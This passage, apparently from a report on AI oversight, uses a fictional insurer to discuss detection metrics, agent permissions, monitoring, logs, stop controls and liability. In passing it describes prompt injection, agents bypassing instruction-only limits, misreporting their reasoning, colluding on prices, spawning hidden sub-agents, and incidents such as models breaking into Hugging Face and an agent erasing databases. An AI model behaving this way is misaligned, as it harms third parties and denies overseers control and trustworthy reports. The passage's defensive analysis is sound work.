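Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

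| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged cases that are really harmful is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would read about 112 flagged cases for each harmful one she found. Reviewing every flagged case at ten minutes each would take her roughly 1,700 hours, about a year of full-time work. After a hundred false alarms, she may no longer be reading very carefully.

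A detector that caught all 100 harmful cases would barely help, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false alarms helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless case in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged cases would be harmful. A second detector that checked the flagged cases could reduce false alarms by a similar amount, provided it didn't make the same mistakes as the first, but it would also miss some harmful cases that the first had caught.

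The number of alarms is a poor indicator of safety for the same reason. If harmful cases doubled to 200, total alarms would rise from 10,089 to 10,178, an increase of less than 1%, which a supervisor watching a graph of alarms would not notice. Better indicators are the number of cases reviewers confirm as harmful and the number of planted harmful cases the detector catches. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases wouldn't reveal much here, since only about one in 99,000 is harmful.

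The same detector works well where harm is common. If 300 of 1,000 claims in one district are underpaid, it would flag 270 of them and only 7 of the other 700. This is another reason to compare average payments by district before anyone reads individual files.

### A small set of indicators for Pellworth

Five indicators would cover most of what could go wrong with Pellworth's claims. The last column gives the action level, the value at which the company must act. The figures assume 20,000 claims a year, spread evenly over 50 districts.

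| Indicator | Denominator | Source | Independent check | Action level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments as a share of local repair costs, by district | Repair costs, minus the deductions the policy allows, for all claims paid that quarter | Claims records and local builders' prices | Surveyors value 5% of the damaged homes before repairs start; the supervisor picks the homes | Below 95%: handlers decide the district's claims until Pellworth finds the cause |
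| Claims wrongly rejected | 300 rejected claims, drawn at random each quarter | A second handler, who can't see the first decision | An outside claims expert repeats 30 of them | 7 or more: review every rejection that quarter |
| Decisions reversed after a complaint or appeal | All decisions that quarter, with the number challenged shown separately | Complaints files | The insurance ombudsman's records | More than 5 per 1,000 decisions, or an unexplained halving of challenges: investigate |
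| Planted errors that handlers miss | 50 invented claims with known errors, mixed into each quarter's work | System logs | The supervisor writes 10 of the 50 | More than 10: give handlers fewer files and retrain them |
| Changes released without a full test | All changes to the model, instructions, data or scaffold | Pellworth's record of changes | The host's record of model versions, and an inspector's comparison of the live system with the record | Any: restore the previous version until the test is complete |

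The first indicator measures something very close to the outcome. Each district has about 100 claims a quarter, so if claims vary as much as in the earlier audit example, the standard error is 2 percentage points. A district that is paid fairly would fall below 95% by chance about once in 160 quarters. Pellworth makes 200 such comparisons a year and should expect about one false alarm. The district with the old discount, where payments are 15% too low, would almost certainly fall below 95% in its first quarter.

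The second action level also allows for chance. If 1% of the system's rejections are wrong, a sample of 300 rejections will contain three wrong ones on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. If 4% are wrong, the sample will contain seven or more about 95% of the time.

Missed errors and untested changes are early warnings, since both can get worse before any policyholder loses money. Reversed decisions come after the harm, and a fall in their number can be a bad sign. If policyholders challenge half as many decisions while the number of claims stays the same, they may be happier, or Pellworth may have made the complaints form harder to find.

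Pellworth and its supervisor should treat these action levels as first guesses and adjust them after a year of normal figures. They should wait longer before tying money to the levels. If a manager's bonus depended on the first indicator, he could earn it by correcting the settlements or by asking for price lists from the cheapest builders in each district. The ratio would look equally good in both cases until the surveyors had valued their sample of homes.

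## What changes when the deployed system can take actions?

When Pellworth's system only proposed payments, a mistaken payment cost nothing until a handler approved it. Once the system pays claims below €2,000 by itself, the money may leave the bank before anyone at Pellworth opens the file. Pellworth has turned its claims system into an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and taking actions in other systems.

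To settle a small claim, Pellworth's agent looks up the policy, examines the photographs, gets local repair prices from an outside service, writes to the policyholder and instructs the bank to pay. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices. Pellworth's agent could send an incorrect letter and an incorrect payment within the same minute.

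Most of these steps also involve systems that belong to someone else. The bank and the price service took no part in Pellworth's tests and may not know that software is sending the requests. The worst errors can affect organisations with no connection to the task, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which had not deployed them.

The text an agent reads is also a risk, because an outsider can plant instructions in it and hope the agent follows them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Pellworth's agent reads documents from people who want money from Pellworth. Nearly all of these people are honest, but a dishonest document used to have to get past a handler before Pellworth paid out.

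How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its model. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do with its tools and permissions, and autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. Pellworth could let an agent read policy records and pay only the bank account already on file, or it could let an agent running the same model change the account too. A test of the model would give the same result for both, so a supervisor has to ask for the list of permissions to assess the risk.

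### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to settle a claim, and has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a claim is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

An engineer could truthfully report that every step is 99.9% accurate even though about one claim in 20, or roughly 490 in 10,000, would contain an error.

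| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

Real errors are seldom independent. A confusing policy may cause mistakes at many steps of the same claim, so fewer claims go wrong, but the ones that do are badly wrong. An early mistake can also spoil everything after it. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little. At Pellworth, the agent might misread the date of a storm, pick a policy that had expired by then, reject the claim and send a letter explaining why. Every step after the first would be correct for the information it received. Some errors do no harm, and later steps catch others, as when the payments software rejects an account number that doesn't exist.

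Pellworth should therefore count errors in finished claims, and use accuracy per step to find where they come from. Neither number would reveal the old discount, because the agent would apply it to every claim in the district and no step would appear to fail.

Several agents can also cause trouble together even when each does what its owner wanted. IMDA describes a customer-service agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Pricing agents at different companies might observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. If local repair firms used such agents for their quotes, Pellworth's payments could rise across a region, and an inspection of Pellworth alone would find nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for agents whose prices move together, which would require data from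 many companies.

### Permissions and reversible actions

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the ministry responsible, describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA issued a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them, so it would suit Pellworth well if Pellworth were in Singapore. Other authorities have also begun to publish on agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* mentions a note on agents and data protection from the CNIL, France's data-protection authority.

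Under the framework, a company should judge the risk of each use before building it. Risk rises if the agent can see sensitive data, reach outside systems, change records as well as read them, or do things that are hard to undo. It also rises with the complexity of the task and the number of agents involved. If an outside supplier provides the agent, the company has to consider how little it can see of the agent's workings.

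One of the framework's cases comes from Dayos, a business-software company that gave its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the employee who asked has confirmed; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
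| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the accounts structure | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it shows that an ordinary company can do it without a research department. The evidence that it works is thin, though, because the case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate. Dayos also classes access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing an employee's access to a confidential folder doesn't undo what the employee has already read.

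Pellworth could copy the method. Its agent might request missing photographs and pay small claims to the account on file without approval, while a handler would have to approve any change of account. Rejections are harder to classify. A policyholder whose claim is rejected may spend a week under a leaking roof before a handler reverses the decision. An engineer might well class rejections as low-risk anyway, because they are reversible and no money leaves Pellworth. Pellworth should judge reversibility by the effect on the policyholder, and have a person confirm every rejection.

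How a company enforces a limit matters as much as the limit itself. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends requiring human approval through controls in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. Pellworth would do better to have its payments software refuse any payment over €2,000 that the agent requests than to write that limit only in the agent's instructions.

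### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues want overseers to have "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They examine three ways to get this information but do not recommend that governments require any of them yet, because the costs and the effects on privacy need more study.

An agent identifier is a label on what the agent sends out. It can show only that an agent is involved, or it can name the particular agent and link to a card with details such as who runs it, which model it uses and what it has permission to do. Pellworth's bank could then apply different checks to a payment request from the agent than to one from a member of staff. If a regulator received complaints about an agent, it could use the identifier to find the company responsible and ask for an investigation or a shutdown.

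*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents and found that only seven publish stable identifying details that a website can check. Six identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets the receiving site verify where they came from.

Companies also disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring some websites' rules for automated visitors by arguing that an AI assistant works just like a human one. The comparison is weaker for payments, because a bank wants to know whether the customer or an assistant is giving the order.

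Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen and stopping those that break a rule. Software has to do most of it because agents are too fast and numerous for people to check. The software must decide at once, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out personal data. It could stop Pellworth's agent from paying the same account nine times in an hour. It would not detect the underpaid district, where each payment looks reasonable alone. Loose rules would also produce many false alarms. But real-time monitoring doesn't require storing the data, which makes it easier to reconcile with privacy.

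An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. Investigators need it to find out what happened, so it must still exist when a problem comes to light. A policyholder may not discover that her payout was too small until the builder's final bill arrives months later. By then, a host that keeps traffic for 30 days will have deleted its copy.

No single party would hold the whole record of what Pellworth's agent did.

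| Record | Who would hold it | What a supervisor could learn from it | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and card | Pellworth, and every organisation that receives a request | Which agent acted and who answers for it | Whether the action was right |
| Permissions | Pellworth; the bank, for limits on the account | What the agent could have done | What it did |
| Activity log | Pellworth | Each step, the tool used and the version running | What happened outside Pellworth |
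| Model inputs and outputs | The host, often briefly or not at all | What the model received and produced | Actions by other software |
| Payment record | The bank | Amount, time and recipient | The reason for the payment |
| Approvals and stops | Pellworth | Who approved an action and how quickly | Whether that person read the file |

An insurance supervisor can usually demand Pellworth's own records. She may need another authority's help to get the bank's, and she may have no power over a host abroad. Comparing two sources would still be worthwhile whenever she can get them. If Pellworth's log shows 812 payments in a week and the bank's shows 815, three payments are missing from the agent's log.

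Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's records can also be records of the people it serves, which a government could misuse for surveillance. They suggest giving each party only the detail its task requires. Pellworth's supervisor could work from monthly totals for each district and see names and addresses only for the claims she samples.

These measures work best when a company runs the agent as a service for others, because that company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. A business that downloads a model and runs an agent on its own machines may leave no record with anyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help detect very large deployments of this kind, but Pellworth's agent would be much too small to be noticed this way.

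### How people oversee agents in practice

Requiring a person to approve every action, though it sounds safest, soon defeats the purpose of having an agent. A claims handler who took ten seconds to approve each of 50 steps would spend more than eight minutes on one claim, and could perhaps have settled a simple claim herself in that time.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues make this argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), using the example of an agent that handles dozens of letters an hour for a researcher. If she approves each letter, she gains little from the agent. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has offended a colleague or revealed a confidence. They propose that she do most of the work beforehand by writing the agent's rules and values and the conditions under which it must refer a case to her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs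 and improves the rules.

Their paper is philosophical and doesn't test whether people can do this well. It acknowledges that the arrangement can fail at several points, and Pellworth could fail at any of them. Its managers might not think to write a rule about differences between districts. Engineers might code a good rule incorrectly, the agent might not follow it, or the person inspecting the logs might miss the breach.

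There is little direct evidence of how people oversee agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers who used coding agents, most of them daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and instead put their effort into setting limits, planning the task with the agent and, above all, reviewing the result.

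Developers had reasons for not watching the agent as it worked. Many broke their work into small tasks, which an agent finished quickly and a person could check afterwards. The agent's running account of its reasoning was also unreliable. One developer estimated that it gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, yet always sounded confident. Intervening halfway often failed too, and one participant had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

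Developers found it slow to review code they hadn't written, and they had to reread it after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. To save time, they took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. One developer, however, read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on.

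Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the details may be out of date. The participants were also experienced programmers in well-resourced companies. A claims handler would probably find an agent harder to oversee. The most important difference is that developers can usually inspect code before they release it. If Pellworth's handlers relied on reviewing payments afterwards, policyholders would already have received the money.

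Pellworth therefore needs human approval at the few points where a mistake would be hard to undo, and it needs to check that people are reviewing the actions they approve. IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Pellworth can consider these figures together with the share of planted errors that its handlers catch.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

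Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 have a documented way for the user to pause or stop them. Four have none, although they work autonomously. Three of these (HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) are business products. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

An all-or-nothing switch is hard to use. Suppose a severe storm brings Pellworth thousands of claims in one weekend, and the manager on duty suspects that the agent is overpaying for broken windows. If she can stop only the whole system, people with destroyed roofs will have to wait too, so she may let the agent run until Monday. With a finer control, she could send window claims to a handler and let the agent keep processing the rest.

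The cost of waiting is easy to estimate:

loss = claims per hour × average error × hours until someone stops the agent

If the agent settles 60 claims an hour, overpays by €300 on average, and runs unchecked from six o'clock on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning, it will make 3,720 wrong payments and lose about €1.1 million. If the payments software instead halts the agent automatically once it has paid out €200,000, and the average payment is €1,200, the agent will stop after about 167 claims, in less than three hours, and lose about €50,000.

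The limit of €2,000 per claim would not have helped, because each payment was below it. An agent that can make payments also needs a limit on the total it pays out. This limit will sometimes halt the agent when nothing is wrong, particularly after a storm, so Pellworth must have someone on call who can check a sample of payments and let the agent continue.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. Chan and colleagues note that an agent may have started other agents to do parts of the task, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect this. Payments may also be waiting in a queue. A proper stop has to shut down the other agents and cancel the queued payments. Pellworth can then correct an underpayment by sending the rest of the money, but recovering an overpayment that a policyholder has already given to a builder will be much harder.

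### Why ordinary remedies for delegation weaken

Economists and lawyers have studied how to keep people honest when they do work for others. An employer can reward good work, monitor employees, and dismiss or sue those who cause harm. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with AI agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

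Pellworth can offer a claims handler a bonus for accurate settlements, but software has no use for money. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that a company would have to understand what "motivates" an agent, or assume that it responds to human incentives. A manager can read a third of a handler's files and ask her to explain the odd ones, but can't read that many when an agent settles 60 an hour, and the agent's explanation may not describe what produced the payment. The threat of dismissal makes a handler careful in advance, whereas withdrawing an agent only prevents further harm.

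Kolt says only that these remedies might fail. Agents are also in some ways easier to control than people, because a company can restrict, monitor and test them more than any employee would accept. Pellworth can block an agent from every system it doesn't need, record each step it takes, and test a copy on a thousand invented claims before letting the agent handle a real one. Kolt concludes that governing agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility and clearer liability.

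The remedies also remain largely effective against Pellworth itself, because it responds to financial incentives and can be sued. Under the general principles of American law that Gabison and Xian examine, a company can be liable if it chose an agent without reasonable care, or failed to supervise it, and someone else was harmed as a result. If the agent delegates parts of the task to other agents, their mistakes are more likely to count as a failure of supervision. How much supervision a company owes depends on the circumstances.

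Gabison and Xian reason largely from hypothetical cases. Other scholars would prefer to hold the agent's maker responsible under product liability, because a customer may be unable to find or repair a defect. Under either approach, the injured person has to learn that something went wrong. A supervisor can make this easier by requiring a company to keep its agent's logs at least until a customer's deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

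### What the companies behind agents disclose

A business buying an agent can find out a lot about its features but much less about its safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2025 or told them directly. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were blank.

| What the companies document | Agents, out of 30 |
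|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Stable identifying details that a website can check | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent, beyond one on its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because the researchers didn't test the agents. They sent their findings to the companies for correction, but only four replied with substantive comments. The Index describes the market at the end of 2025, and some companies have probably published more since.

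The gaps are largest for business platforms, the kind of product Pellworth would buy. Safety information was missing for 66% of the entries on these platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. The companies behind them mostly present safety as data security and compliance certificates. A certificate may reassure Pellworth that strangers can't read its files, but it doesn't show whether an agent will pay the right amount.

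HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, is an example of a downstream company that sells agents to other businesses. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models. Customers create an agent by filling in a template. By default, the agent needs approval before it acts, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but it has not published the method or the results.

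Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed agent of this kind as a joint product, in which neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully see or control the other's part. Sellers of business platforms also tend to rely on the customer to tell people they are dealing with AI. If the customer assumes the platform does this, people may not be told at all.

The Index covers agents as products, so an error in one customer's deployment would not appear in it. No comparable survey covers the businesses that use agents.

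### Noticing an incident and telling those affected

Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns, several involving prompt injection. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in Perplexity's Comet, which is a good reason for companies to give outsiders a way to report problems. Eighteen of the agents' makers do so through a disclosure scheme or a reward for finding faults.

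Other failures are discovered because the damage is obvious. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention that an agent from Replit, which sells coding tools, erased databases. The owner of a database will notice that it is missing, but when an agent pays 15% too little, everything still looks normal. Public reports of agent incidents therefore probably overrepresent dramatic failures. Well-documented cases at companies like Pellworth, which use agents in an ordinary business, are still hard to find.

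The organisation that notices an incident may not be the one harmed by it, so incidents need to be reported as well as noticed. In September 2026, Australia's government received a report about an agent's access to a Medicare portal in June. Those dates don't show how much of the delay came before anyone noticed the access and how much came after. An overseer should ask when an incident was noticed and when it was reported, since better monitoring would shorten the delay in noticing and a firm deadline would shorten the delay in reporting.

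A test may also involve an outside contractor. One company, Irregular, was involved in the 2026 test incidents at both Meta and Google. The contractor may hold the logs while its client holds the model and a third organisation sees the effects. The contract between the contractor and its client should specify who must warn the third organisation, and how soon. Pellworth needs the same clause if it hires a firm to test its agent, particularly if the test connects to a real bank or price service.

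When something goes wrong in the agent's daily work, the bank will often notice first. Its fraud team might see 14 payments to one account on a Saturday night and block the fifteenth. The team can't tell whether the agent's other payments that evening were wrong too, and Pellworth's offices are closed. If the agent's identifier included a phone number that somebody answers at weekends, the bank could ask Pellworth to stop the agent.
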